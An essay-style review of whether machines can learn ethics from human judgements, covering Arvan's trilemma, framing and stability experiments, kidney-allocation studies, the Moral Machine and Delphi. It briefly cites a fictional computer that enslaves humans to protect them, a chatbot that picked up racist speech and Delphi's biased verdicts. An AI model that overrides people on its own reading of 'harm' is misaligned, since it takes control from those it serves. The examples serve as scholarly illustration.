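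Sayre-McCord's reply probably rescues moral philosophy from the simplest version of the argument, but it creates a problem for the human-centred approach. A designer who surveys the public would have to decide whose answers count as genuine moral thought, and Sayre-McCord admits that the criteria are open to dispute. Loeb's argument is also less relevant to the kidney case than it first appears, because people can rank A and B without agreeing on whether "ought" states a fact, and a system can learn the ranking without settling that question.

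### Arvan's trilemma for machines

A designer who accepts that moral words are meaningful still has to give a machine some way of interpreting them. Arvan argues in *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics* that the usual ways all fail.

A designer can define moral terms strictly. Arvan imagines cautious programmers applying Kant's demand never to treat people merely as means. They interpret it as a ban on using physical force against anyone who is not using force themselves. The machine could not then drag a pedestrian off an unsafe bridge. Programmers could add an exception, but there is no agreed list of exceptions, and some critics of rule-based ethics think there could never be one. Arvan expects any strict definition to produce verdicts that most people find mechanical or inhuman.

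If the designer defines moral terms loosely, the machine may find loopholes. Arvan cites the film *I, Robot*, in which a computer must not let humans come to harm. It concludes that humans harm one another whenever they are free, and sets out to enslave them for their own protection. People exploit loose definitions too. Arvan imagines a psychopath who watches someone he hates drown and tells himself that he did not kill the man, but only failed to help. The designer could rule out such readings in advance, but that brings back the problem of strict definitions. A strict ban on enslavement, for example, would have no exceptions, yet Arvan thinks that even temporary enslavement could be justified if it were the only way to prevent a nuclear war that would kill everyone.

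The remaining option is to let the machine learn the meanings from human behaviour, in which case it will copy human failings as well. Arvan cites a Microsoft chatbot that in 2016 picked up racist and genocidal speech in less than a day. The example is dated, because developers of language models now add further training that rewards some answers and discourages others, so a model need not repeat everything it has read. But someone has to decide which answers to reward, and therefore what counts as a failing.

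Adopting an ethical theory does not avoid the trilemma, because its terms need interpreting too. For utilitarians, "happiness" could mean pleasure, the satisfaction of desires, the satisfaction of informed desires, or a list of things that are good for people whether they want them or not. Kantians disagree about whether respecting people requires their actual consent, their possible consent, or acting on principles they would rationally agree to from an impartial standpoint. The utilitarian's choice of meaning could matter in the kidney case. B's wish to see her children grow up counts directly if happiness is the satisfaction of desires, but only through its effect on how she feels if happiness is pleasure. So theory-led designers cannot simply cite the vagueness of ordinary words against their rivals.

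Yet the trilemma does not show that "harm" or "autonomy" is incoherent. Most of it concerns vagueness and disagreement. A word is vague if it is sometimes unclear whether it applies, and incoherent if its meaning implies that it both applies and does not apply to the same case. It may be unclear whether a month's delay on the waiting list harms a patient, but it is clear that a fatal delay does. Designers can also combine strict definitions with human judgement, as legislators do when they define some terms tightly and leave others to courts. An organ programme can define "benefit" as expected years of life, for example, and have doctors review unusual cases. Such a definition will sometimes give the wrong result, but in a much narrower range of cases than Arvan has in mind.

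Arvan's own solution is to give machines what he calls mental time-travel, the human capacity to imagine possible pasts and futures. People who imagine how their choices might turn out worry about regretting them. He argues that this worry makes it rational to follow four principles of fairness: minimising coercion, helping one another, negotiating fair compromises when these aims conflict, and developing the character to do all this reliably. A machine with the same capacity and motives would settle the meaning of moral words in six steps:

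1. It estimates which people are generally motivated by the four principles.
2. It treats those people as the moral community.
3. It finds the range of meanings that this community accepts, correcting for unequal bargaining power.
4. It chooses the best meaning for the situation from within or near that range.
5. It responds to people's reactions.
6. Its choice then becomes part of the evidence about what the community accepts.

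The computer in the film would have detected that its idea of protection horrified people, and dropped the idea. When the community is divided, for example over whether a car should sacrifice a family friend's children to save a larger number of strangers, Arvan expects the machine to leave the driver in control.

He supports his psychological claims with experiments, including some in which people saved more money and were less inclined to lie or cheat after researchers prompted them to think about their futures. These findings make it plausible that foresight restrains behaviour, but they do not show that it helps people interpret words. Someone can imagine the future vividly and still be unsure whether withholding a treatment is a harm.

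The trilemma also seems to return, because a machine cannot identify people who want to minimise coercion until it knows what coercion is. Opponents of abortion think that it wrongs the fetus, and their critics think that banning it coerces women, so each side could use the first step to exclude the other. Arvan anticipates the general worry and replies that a machine with human capacities would interpret the four principles as humans do when they reason properly. But designers were looking for a standard of proper reasoning, and the reply assumes that the machine already has one. The proposal is more useful as advice on procedure. A machine that is about to act on an unusual reading of "harm" should treat people's likely horror as a warning, and should hand over the decision when accepted readings support different decisions.

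### Different standards for humans and machines

Machines that learn from human judgements also need information about who is being judged. In *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, published in Scientific American, César Hidalgo describes dozens of experiments in which he and his team presented thousands of Americans with the same events, attributed to either a human or a machine. In one, an excavator accidentally digs up a grave, and in another, an alert system fails to warn a coastal town of a tsunami. People were less forgiving of machines than of humans in accidents, especially when someone was physically hurt.

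The team then built a statistical model to predict how wrong people would find an event, based on how harmful and how intentional they thought it was. Hidalgo's summary is that "People judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes." In the model, wrongness depended almost entirely on harm for machines but on harm multiplied by intention for humans, so a serious injury that a human caused unintentionally had a low predicted wrongness.

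This model uses perceived intention to predict judgements of wrongness, but Knobe found that the badness of an outcome can itself lead people to see an intention. The model may therefore predict people's answers well without showing the order in which they reach them.

The double standard is not necessarily inconsistent either. Most machines have no intentions to assess, and people have long judged tools by how well they work. Another study that Hidalgo mentions, about a student who throws a glass bottle at a protest, found a clearer failure to treat like cases alike. People reacted more strongly when the student belonged to a movement opposed to their own politics. The effect did not appear for nonpolitical offences such as drunk driving.

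The standard a machine should learn depends on its task. A system that advises someone on whether to forgive a friend needs the standard people apply to humans, because the friend's intentions matter. That standard is a poor guide to the machine's own choices, however. A system that learned from judgements of people might give very little weight to accidental harm, even though preventing accidents is a large part of what its designers want. The standard people apply to machines is better suited to this purpose, though it may give too little weight to wrongs that leave no visible injury, such as deception. Both standards also come from judgements made after the outcome is known, whereas a machine has to choose beforehand. Designers who consult the public about allocating kidneys should therefore ask what the allocation system ought to do, since people's views on how much to blame a doctor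 may not answer that question.

### Mistakes and real conflicts

Some strange answers may be mistakes in applying a sound concept. Someone who gets a long multiplication wrong still has the concept of multiplication, and usually accepts correction. Hopster notes that surveys often capture quick guesses and emotional reactions, and that some philosophers trust only the answers people give after a Socratic dialogue. But he adds that nobody can assume the considered answers would be different.

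Designers can check this by showing the same person both versions of a case. If she notices that she judged the two bottle-throwers differently and withdraws one verdict, her first answers contained a mistake. If she gives a reason for calling the chairman's harm intentional but his help unintentional, the asymmetry is probably part of her concept. Evidence of incoherence would be stronger if she kept both answers while insisting that no difference between the cases could justify them. Without such a check, designers could too easily dismiss any inconvenient answer as an error.

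The experiments bear most directly on intention and causation. The surveys on objectivity concern the status of moral claims more than which acts people call wrong. For harm and autonomy, Arvan's case rests mainly on disagreement about how to interpret moral terms. Doubts about intention and causation matter little in the kidney case, because either choice passes over one patient and neither is aimed at a patient's death. If passing over a patient counts as intentionally harming them, it does so for both A and B. These doubts matter much more for a car that can either stay in its lane and let several people die or swerve and kill one, because one option causes a death and the other merely allows deaths.

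## How consistent people's moral judgements are

People judge clear moral cases consistently and close cases noticeably less so. Psychologists have tested this by rewording a case, changing the order of questions, repeating a case on another day, and checking whether people's trade-offs are consistent with one another. Several of the main studies share an author, the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong of Duke University, who argued in 2008 that framing effects undermine moral intuitions.

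### Wording and order

In the best-known framing experiment, published in 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. As McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) recount in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, 72 per cent favoured the certain programme. Another group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would certainly die, and under the second, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would. Only 22 per cent favoured the certain programme.

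The order in which people read cases also affects their judgements. Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron (1996) told participants about a man who lies to a buyer about a defect in the car he is selling. Some read first about a buyer who was a stranger, then an acquaintance, then a friend, and 88 per cent of them thought it worse to lie to the friend than to the stranger. Only 66 per cent of those who read the stories in the opposite order thought so.

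Sinnott-Armstrong built his argument on results like these. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, sets it out in five steps, which in paraphrase are:

1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances that make them unreliable, and ought to know this, those intuitions need support from other beliefs before they are justified.
2. Where framing affects a moral intuition, that intuition is unreliable.
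3. Framing affects people's moral intuitions in many kinds of situation.
4. People ought to know that.
5. So in those situations, moral intuitions are not justified without such support.

The argument is against the view that some moral judgements need no support from other beliefs. It does not undermine every moral belief, since people may be able to defend a belief by inferring it from others. If the argument succeeds, a designer cannot treat people's quick judgements about cases as good evidence in themselves.

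Demaree-Cotton accepts the first step but thinks the second is too strong. A framing effect might change one verdict in a hundred or ninety in a hundred, and only a high rate would make intuitions unreliable. She estimated the rate as the difference between the percentages of people who gave a particular answer under each framing. In the car story, the percentages were 88 and 66, so she put the chance that order decided a given person's answer at 22 per cent. The average across the statistically significant effects she collected, most of them order effects, was about 20 per cent. On this estimate, about 80 per cent of judgements would have been the same under the other framing.

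Sinnott-Armstrong suggested that a belief is not justified if it has a 45 per cent chance of being wrong. Someone whose yes-or-no verdict changes with the framing is wrong under one of the two framings. If both framings are equally common, a 20 per cent rate of switching therefore means that at least 10 per cent of answers are wrong. The error rate could be higher, because people can also be wrong under both framings, but framing effects alone do not bring it close to 45 per cent.

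However, McDonald and colleagues object to the way she calculated the 80 per cent. Most framing experiments show each version to a different group, so they measure the change in the totals but not how many individuals would have switched. Suppose 60 per cent approve of an act under one wording and 40 per cent under another. This could mean that 20 per cent of people would switch from approval to disapproval, or that 35 per cent would switch that way and 15 per cent the other way, in which case the wording would decide half the participants' answers. The gap between groups is therefore the minimum share of people who would switch. To count the switches directly, researchers must show both versions to the same people, as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) did in *Moral framing effects within subjects* for four types of framing effect. They concluded that their results strengthened the case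 against the reliability of some moral judgements, which is a narrower claim than the 2008 one.

The largest body of evidence on wording is the meta-analysis by McDonald and colleagues, which pools 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. It covers only descriptions that stressed either good or bad outcomes, such as lives saved or lives lost. When different groups saw the two versions, their judgements differed on average by half a standard deviation (d = 0.50). If opinion would otherwise be evenly divided, roughly 60 per cent would favour an option under one wording and 40 per cent under the other. This gap is about as large as Demaree-Cotton's average, so the two sides disagree less about the size of framing effects than about what it implies.

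The true effect may be smaller. Small studies that found weak effects seemed to be missing from the published record, and when McDonald and colleagues added 93 hypothetical results to make up for them, the estimate fell to 0.22, or roughly 54 per cent against 46. The pooled figure also depends heavily on the disease problem, because 207 of the 243 effects in their comparison of scenarios came from that problem or an adaptation of it. Demaree-Cotton had left it out because participants in it say what they would choose, rather than what is morally right.

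Some critics deny that the two versions of the disease problem are equivalent. A reader might take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be saved, and "400 people will die" to mean that at least 400 will die. On that reading, it makes sense to prefer the certain programme only under the first wording. This may explain some of the answers, but it doesn't explain why the order of two stories about a dishonest car seller should matter.

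How much unreliability is tolerable also depends on what is at stake. *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* (McDonald, Yin and colleagues, 2019), a reply to the philosopher Joshua May, argues that framing would cause trouble even if, as May believed, it affected only a minority of judgements. An error rate of 10 per cent may be acceptable in casual advice but is hard to accept in a program that allocates organs. Framing can also change how strongly people hold a view without reversing it, a problem that *Reliable but not home free?* (2016) raises for moral philosophy. This would also be a problem for a points system, because a designer who asks how much waiting time should count needs to know the strength of people's judgements as well as their direction.

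### Whether training helps

In 2012 Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that changing the order of paired moral cases affected professional philosophers' judgements as much as those of other academics. If framing effects came from inexperience, philosophers should have shown smaller ones. The order also affected which principles philosophers accepted. Depending on the order of the preceding cases, 62 or 46 per cent endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them.

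Schwitzgebel and Cushman then looked for conditions under which expertise would help. For *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone judged two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone acts. In one version, flipping a switch diverts the boxcar onto a sidetrack, killing one person. In the other, the only way to save the five is to push a hiker into the boxcar's path, or to drop a person there through a trapdoor.

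The share of participants who rated pushing and switching as equally bad was 24 per cent when the switch case came first and 45 per cent when it came second. Most of this change came from ratings of the switch case, which averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, on a scale where 7 was extremely bad. The average rating of pushing changed by only 0.3. Some participants may have rated the switch more harshly to be consistent with having just condemned the push. If so, trying to be consistent within a session made their answers depend on the order of the questions.

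Philosophers showed order effects of about the same size as everyone else. The wording of the disease problem, and of a similar story about a nuclear meltdown, also affected them just as much. When the options mentioned deaths, 79 per cent of philosophers chose the gamble, compared with 32 per cent when the options mentioned lives saved. For the other academics, the figures were 83 and 43 per cent.

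Half of the participants were told to think about other ways of describing the case and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. This doubled the typical time spent on the first trolley case from 49 to 98 seconds, but neither kind of effect became smaller. Fifteen seconds is little time for philosophical reflection, but the 40 per cent of philosophers who reported already having a stable opinion about the trolley problem were affected by order no less than the rest. When the switch case came second, the share who rated the two trolley cases equally bad rose from 26 to 56 per cent among ethics specialists and from 42 to 52 per cent among other philosophers. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance, so it does not show that order affects ethicists more.

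The evidence for order effects is weaker for principles than for cases. In the 2015 study, the order of the trolley cases made no detectable difference to philosophers' support for the doctrine of double effect, which was 59 per cent in one order and 62 in the other. Principles may therefore be steadier than verdicts, although philosophers' views on whether harming someone face to face is worse did depend on which cases they had read. These experiments tested quick verdicts, not the quality of arguments, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite other research in which philosophers did better than comparison groups at reasoning tasks. A designer who wants to avoid framing effects will probably gain little by giving the same questionnaire to ethicists instead of the public.

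### The same case on another day

Changes in moral judgements over time could be harmless if people had reconsidered them. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, tested this with 288 people, nearly all of them British. Participants read six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five and rated on a seven-point scale whether the agent should do it. Six to eight days later they rated the same dilemmas in the same order, with only the characters' names changed. About half of the ratings changed at least slightly. On average, 14 per cent crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse, and this share ranged from 8 to 20 per cent across the dilemmas. Fifty-four per cent of participants reversed at least one verdict, and most of those reversed only one, so the reversals did not come from a few erratic people.

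The researchers invited people back for a third round to find out whether they had changed their minds for reasons, and 241 gave usable answers. A considered change should last, but people who had changed a verdict once were more likely to change it again. Participants who said that thought or discussion had changed their mind accounted for fewer than a fifth of the reversals. Both findings suggest that most of the changes were arbitrary, although self-reports are only a rough guide to people's reasons. Some changes may have been careless answers to a paid online survey rather than changes of moral view.

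Two studies have measured how stable people's choices are in kidney allocation, with cases much like the one used here. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to choose which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Each participant judged 60 pairs per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The same six pairs appeared in every session. Their first study recruited 30 people, and their second, which used more complex patient profiles, recruited 82. They analysed only those who answered at least half of the questions, which left 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second.

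In the second study, three of the repeated pairs were easy, and participants gave their own usual answer to them more than 99 per cent of the time. The other three divided opinion, and stability fell to between 86 and 88 per cent. One of these pairs was:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years gained | 10 | 20 |
| Elderly dependants | 1 | 0 |
| Years waiting | 5 | 3 |
| Weekly hours of work after transplant | 20 | 40 |
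| Weight | underweight | obese |

Participants chose Patient A 53 per cent of the time. Some always gave the same answer to the difficult pairs, while others split their answers evenly between the two patients. Only 5 of the 52 participants never changed their answer to any of the six pairs.

These percentages make people look more stable than they would in a survey that asked each question twice. Someone who chooses A nine times out of ten has a stability of 90 per cent, but her one choice of B conflicts with each of her other nine answers, so 9 of the 45 possible pairs of answers (20 per cent) conflict. Measured by pairs of answers, judgements about the difficult kidney cases were probably at least as unstable as those about the dilemmas of sacrificing one person.

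The best predictor of how often participants changed their answers was how close the decision was for them. Boerstler and colleagues estimated from each participant's answers how much weight that person gave to each feature, and used the weights to score the patients. The closer the two patients' scores, the more often the participant changed their answer. The number of differences between the patients did not explain the changes well. Haste does not seem to be the cause either, since participants took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. For the pair in the table, they averaged 13.7 seconds on those answers and 9.1 seconds on their usual ones.

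The results may overstate change over time, because the researchers varied the order of the features and swapped the patients between left and right. This made repeated pairs harder to recognise, but some of the measured instability could be an order effect.

### Unstable answers and changed ways of deciding

In a much larger follow-up study, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,410 people for up to five sessions, about two days apart on average. They analysed the 404 who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks. Each session again contained 60 pairs of patients. Six pairs appeared twice in every session. The patients differed in up to eight features, including dependent children, years gained, waiting time, drinking and criminal record.

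On average, participants departed from their usual answer to a repeated pair 6 to 20 per cent of the time. They were most stable when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and less stable when the features were evenly divided. Inconsistency may be more common in the general population, since people who return for three sessions and pass every check are probably more careful than those who drop out.

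Keswani and colleagues distinguished between giving unstable answers and changing how one decides. A person might always give waiting time the same weight but waver when two patients are nearly equal. Another might give priority to waiting time on Monday and to children on Thursday. To detect changes in how people decided, the researchers fitted a statistical model to each person's 60 answers in each session. They then used each person's models to predict choices in 10,000 random pairs of patients and measured how often the predictions from different sessions agreed, after allowing for chance. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions increased.

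Dividing participants near the middle on both measures gave four groups:

| | Steadier way of deciding | More changeable way of deciding |
|---|---|---|
| More stable answers | 147 people | 49 people |
| Less stable answers | 55 people | 153 people |

People with more stable answers tended to simplify over time, relying more on the features they considered most important. The 55 people with unstable answers but a steadier way of deciding used many features throughout. The 153 whose answers and way of deciding were both unstable also used many features, but considerably changed how much weight they gave each one from session to session.

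The distinction is sound, but the data only partly separate the two kinds of change. If someone answers at random, the models fitted to each session will differ even though she never adopted a new policy. In their earlier study, Boerstler and colleagues invented a decision-maker who followed a fixed list of rules perfectly, and found that models fitted to separate sessions agreed on only 89 per cent of new cases. For real participants the figure was 80 per cent, so about half of the apparent change could be an artefact of fitting a model to 60 answers. Models of different people agreed 73 per cent of the time, only slightly less often than models of the same participant from different sessions.

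Instability made people's choices harder to learn. Keswani and colleagues trained small neural networks on some of each person's answers and tested them on the rest. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable in both respects than for people stable in both. They also trained GPT-2, an early language model, on all participants' answers together. Its error rate was higher than the small networks' for every group, with a gap of 5 points between the most and least stable groups. For the least stable group, networks trained on one session also tended to get worse at predicting later answers.

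A higher error rate may mean only that someone wavers over close cases, or it may mean that she has changed her mind and the system has learned a standard she no longer holds. Her choices alone are not enough to tell which. The gradual simplification may also have occurred either because participants worked out what mattered to them or because they grew tired.

### Approving of a rule and wanting to live under it

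People may also approve of a rule they do not want applied to themselves. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan reported six online surveys about self-driving cars. In one, 76 per cent of participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Yet participants preferred to ride in cars that protected their passengers. They also opposed laws requiring cars to sacrifice passengers, and said such laws would make them less likely to buy a self-driving car.

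These responses are consistent, because judging that something would be right is different from being willing to buy it. Someone can think that generous giving is admirable and still keep her money. However, a manufacturer who learned from purchases would build a different car from one who learned from moral judgements. Opposition to the laws is harder to reconcile with the moral judgement, but people could consistently think that an act is right and that the state should not enforce it.

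Other experiments change who is acting. In one, which Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich reported in 2013, a traveller can save a group of captives by shooting one of them. Demaree-Cotton reports that 53 per cent of people without philosophical training thought a traveller called Jim was obliged to shoot, but only 19 per cent thought so when the traveller was "you". Among philosophers, 9 per cent thought Jim was obliged to shoot and 36 per cent thought they themselves were. Demaree-Cotton doubts that this is a framing effect, because people know far more about their own motives and abilities than about Jim's. The objection is fair, but it is unclear why knowing more about themselves would shift the judgements of philosophers and other people in opposite directions.

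### Trade-offs between lives

Tests of whether people's trade-offs are compatible with each other show more consistency. In Guzmán and colleagues' war dilemma, one country is certain to win but can choose how. If it bombs no civilians, 6 million soldiers will die. If it kills 4 million civilians, the enemy will surrender at once and almost no soldiers will die. It can also kill a number of civilians in between, saving about six soldiers for every four civilians killed. The researchers varied these numbers across 21 scenarios and asked each participant what would be morally right in each one.

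Many people chose compromises, and their judgements satisfied GARP, the economists' test of whether choices could come from one stable ranking. Passing means more for people who compromise, because they have many opportunities to contradict themselves, whereas people who always spare every civilian pass automatically. Suppose that in the scenario above someone spares 1 million of the civilians and saves 4.5 million soldiers. In another scenario, 9 million soldiers and 3 million civilians are at risk, and each civilian killed saves three soldiers. Here she spares 2.5 million civilians and saves 1.5 million soldiers. In each scenario, she could have matched her result in the other and saved additional lives, so no stable ranking that values both kinds of life could produce her answers.

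Guzmán and colleagues presented the result as evidence against the psychologist Joshua Greene's theory of moral judgement. In Greene's theory, an alarm-like emotional response rules out harming innocent people, while slower reasoning adds up costs and benefits. Guzmán and colleagues argued that an absolute prohibition leaves no room for compromise. Greene replied that his theory does allow people to compromise. In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) maintained that the theory still cannot explain compromises that obey the axioms of rational choice. The coherence of the judgements does not depend on which side is right about the mechanism that produces them.

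People's trade-offs can be coherent even if their judgements are unstable over time, as they were in the kidney studies. Guzmán and colleagues propose that the mind sets weights for a particular situation, uses them to rank the options, and then discards them. If so, someone could apply one set of weights across 21 scenarios and a different set the following week. The war experiment tested whether judgements about closely related scenarios fit together, but not whether they would stay the same over time.

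Changing the type of question can also reverse a ranking. *Moral preference reversals* reports six studies with 719 participants in total. When people judged acts separately, they rated killing one person directly to save many as worse than killing one person indirectly to save a few. The order reversed when they compared the two acts side by side, even when the same people did both tasks. A hospital that asks the public to rate patients one at a time could therefore get a different ranking than if it asked them to compare patients.

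### Clear cases and close calls

Most framing experiments use strange dilemmas on which few people have firm views, so their results may exaggerate how inconsistent people are in ordinary life. Research on dilemmas in a foreign language supports this suspicion. *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) combined 46 samples totalling 9,672 people. Participants leaned somewhat more towards saving the greater number when they read a dilemma in a foreign language. The effect was clearest when the agent had to harm someone personally (0.32 standard deviations), and the researchers found no reliable effect for everyday moral judgements.

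People's judgements about which features of a case matter may also be more stable than their verdicts on whole cases. Dabbagh's *Intuitions about moral relevance* discusses a study in which framing did not affect which properties of a case people considered morally relevant. This is encouraging for designers who begin by asking the public whether, say, waiting time should count at all. It does not help them decide how much waiting time should count, and the kidney studies found that people changed their answers to that kind of question.

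People's moral judgements are therefore inconsistent to different degrees over time, across framings and in their trade-offs. In clear kidney cases, people departed from their usual choice in fewer than one answer in a hundred. In difficult cases, rewording, reordering or waiting a week typically changes roughly a tenth to a quarter of verdicts, and more in the disease problem. People's trade-offs are most coherent when they make them in one sitting and in one format.

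The kidney case used here resembles one of the more stable pairs in the study by Keswani and colleagues. In that pair, patient A would also gain 15 years against B's 10, but B had two children, had waited six years longer and had a lower chance of rejecting the organ. A also had a criminal record and was severely obese, which made the choice easier. Without those differences, most people would probably still repeat their answer a few days later, but those who find the two claims nearly equal might not. Boerstler and colleagues point out that unstable answers to close cases are a problem for anyone trying to learn people's priorities, because those answers reveal the most about how a person weighs one claim against another. Almost everyone prefers a patient who is better on every count, whatever weight they give to waiting, so a designer who wants to find out how many years of life a year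 of waiting is worth has to ask about patients like A and B.

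## Does human inconsistency defeat learning ethics from people?

The evidence that people change their answers invites an argument against the human-centred approach as a whole:

1. People's moral judgements are inconsistent.
2. A machine that learns from these judgements inherits their inconsistency.
3. An inconsistent standard can neither guide decisions nor justify them.
4. So a machine's moral standard has to come from somewhere else.

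The usual alternative to learning ethics from people is to use an ethical theory. John Hooker and Tae Wan Kim propose a Kantian theory, for example, and Derek Leben proposes a contractualist one.

The first premise is true of difficult cases, where people change roughly a tenth to a quarter of their verdicts, but barely true of clear ones. Whether the second is true depends on how the machine learns, and two well-known projects lead to different answers.

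### The Moral Machine and its voting system

The Moral Machine is a website, opened in 2016, where visitors decide what a self-driving car should do when it cannot avoid killing someone. Each dilemma has two possible outcomes, and the characters who die in one survive in the other. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million of these decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors most strongly preferred saving humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. They had weaker preferences for saving women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people.

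Despite its size, the survey cannot show how stable these judgements are. The website draws nearly all its dilemmas from about 26 million possibilities, so hardly anyone saw the same dilemma twice.

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used the data to automate decisions. They had 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, an average of 14 each. Their method has four steps:

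1. People compare pairs of outcomes.
2. The system learns a model of each person's preferences, which covers outcomes that person never saw.
3. It combines the individual models into one.
4. When a car faces a dilemma, the system uses the combined model to predict how people would rank the options, and applies a voting rule.

The last step is only for dilemmas that neither engineering nor the law can resolve.

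The model assumes that a person's score for an outcome varies randomly around a fixed average. In the version that Noothigattu and colleagues used, the score for outcome x is normally distributed with mean μₓ and variance ½. The difference between two independent scores then has a variance of 1, so the probability of choosing x over y is Φ(μₓ − μᵧ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The person chooses x half the time if the means are equal, 84 per cent of the time if x's mean is one unit higher, and 99.9 per cent of the time if it is three units higher. This fits the kidney studies, in which people wavered most when two patients were nearly equal. The system treats wavering as information about how close a decision is, so it does not learn a contradiction from inconsistent answers.

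Noothigattu and colleagues also proved that, in this model, the outcome with the highest mean score wins or ties for first place under any voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never counts extra support against an option. Most familiar voting rules meet these conditions. As *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) describes the result, the car would list each option's features, multiply them by the public's combined weights, and choose the option with the highest total. Such a car could not rank options in a circle, and it would always give the same answer to the same case. A system can therefore learn from inconsistent answers and still be consistent, so the second premise is false as a general claim.

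However, the consistency comes from the model's assumptions, under which a change of mind counts as indecision. The theorem also describes the model's simulated voters. With real votes, Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge, different voting rules can produce very different winners.

The way a designer combines people's preferences can also decide the result. Suppose a hospital considers only expected years gained and time spent waiting. In the kidney case, B would gain one year less than A but has waited five years longer, so B wins if a year of waiting is worth more than a fifth of a year of life. Suppose 60 per cent of the public value a year of waiting at a tenth of a year of life, and so choose A, while the other 40 per cent value it at half a year, and so choose B. The average value is 0.26, so a system that averages the weights gives the kidney to B, while a majority vote gives it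 to A. Everyone in this example is consistent, but the designer still has to decide whether strong preferences should outweigh a majority.

A consistent system can also preserve a framing effect. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that the Moral Machine's format produced the apparent wish to treat lives unequally. Visitors had to choose which group would die, so they could not answer that the car should ignore age or status. Several studies that Bigman and Gray ran with a revised format challenged the original conclusion. A car based on the original survey would reproduce the framing effect in every dilemma.

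Other critics object to using the answers as a standard at all. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) points out that three of the researchers who surveyed public opinion also proposed automating decisions with it. Rigley (2022), in *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*, summarises the philosopher Hubert Etienne's argument that adding up uninformed reactions does not produce reasoned knowledge. This objection would apply even if every visitor had been consistent.

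### Delphi

Delphi is a program that takes a short description of an everyday act and returns a verdict such as "it's rude". The Allen Institute for AI released it in October 2021, alongside the paper *Can Machines Learn Morality?* *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a language model was trained on 1.7 million judgements by paid online workers, most of them educated white Americans. Delphi's verdicts matched the workers' judgements on 92.8 per cent of examples it had not seen. The figure for GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, was 79.5 per cent without examples to learn from.

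Many of Delphi's answers struck people as absurd, but absurd answers can still be consistent. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi called it reasonable to spend $15 on Christmas presents for one's children, okay to spend $15,000 or $15 million, and wasteful to spend $15 billion. The threshold for waste is strangely high, but these answers don't contradict each other. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* reports that Delphi called becoming a robot "bad" and becoming a cyborg "acceptable", which someone could defend by arguing that a cyborg is still partly human.

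Some of Delphi's other answers are harder to defend. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, it classed "mass genocide for greater good" as neutral but two paraphrases of it as negative. Delphi is unlikely to have learned this from people with inconsistent views on genocide. Jiang and colleagues note that it sometimes makes mistakes that humans rarely make, so a system can add inconsistencies to those it learns from people.

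Delphi also seems to have learned prejudice. Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 social groups to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3 per cent of them. The rate was about 6 per cent for groups defined by wealth or class, such as the poor and the homeless, and zero for those defined by gender or sexual orientation. When the statements said that people "should have" the right, overall disagreement fell to 0.2 per cent. The drop looks like a framing effect, but "have the right" can also describe the world, and in some places poor people are denied their rights. The unequal treatment of groups is better evidence of inconsistency, because it violates the requirement to treat like cases alike.

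Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, object to the whole project of training models on people's ethical judgments and call such models unsafe at any accuracy. Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as a descriptive model that predicts what people would say. Talat and colleagues reply that a program that labels an act wrong is prescribing, whatever its makers intend. They then argue that the diversity of the training data, which Delphi's makers counted as a strength, becomes a defect, because a moral standard built from conflicting views would contradict itself, even though a description of public opinion should include those views.

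The first point is convincing, because Jiang and colleagues themselves used Delphi to steer a story-writing program towards more morally positive sentences, treating its predictions as a standard. The second goes too far, because a system can learn from people who disagree and still give one answer to each question, as the voting system does.

Talat and colleagues also complain that the data mix morality with other matters. Delphi labelled drinking soy milk as bad for someone allergic to soy, though the concern there is health. Jiang and colleagues defend their broad selection by citing psychologists who see no coherent boundary between moral rules and social conventions. That may justify including table manners but not allergies.

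In the 2025 paper, Jiang and colleagues answer such criticism mostly in general terms. They accept that Delphi is not ready to be an authority on how to live, and say they released its judgements without endorsing them. They also argue that starting from many people's views on simple cases leaves less room for researchers' own values than choosing principles would, and that societies agree about morality more than critics suggest. These are reasonable grounds for studying such a system but weaker grounds for letting one decide anything, and Jiang and colleagues leave that question to theorists and society.

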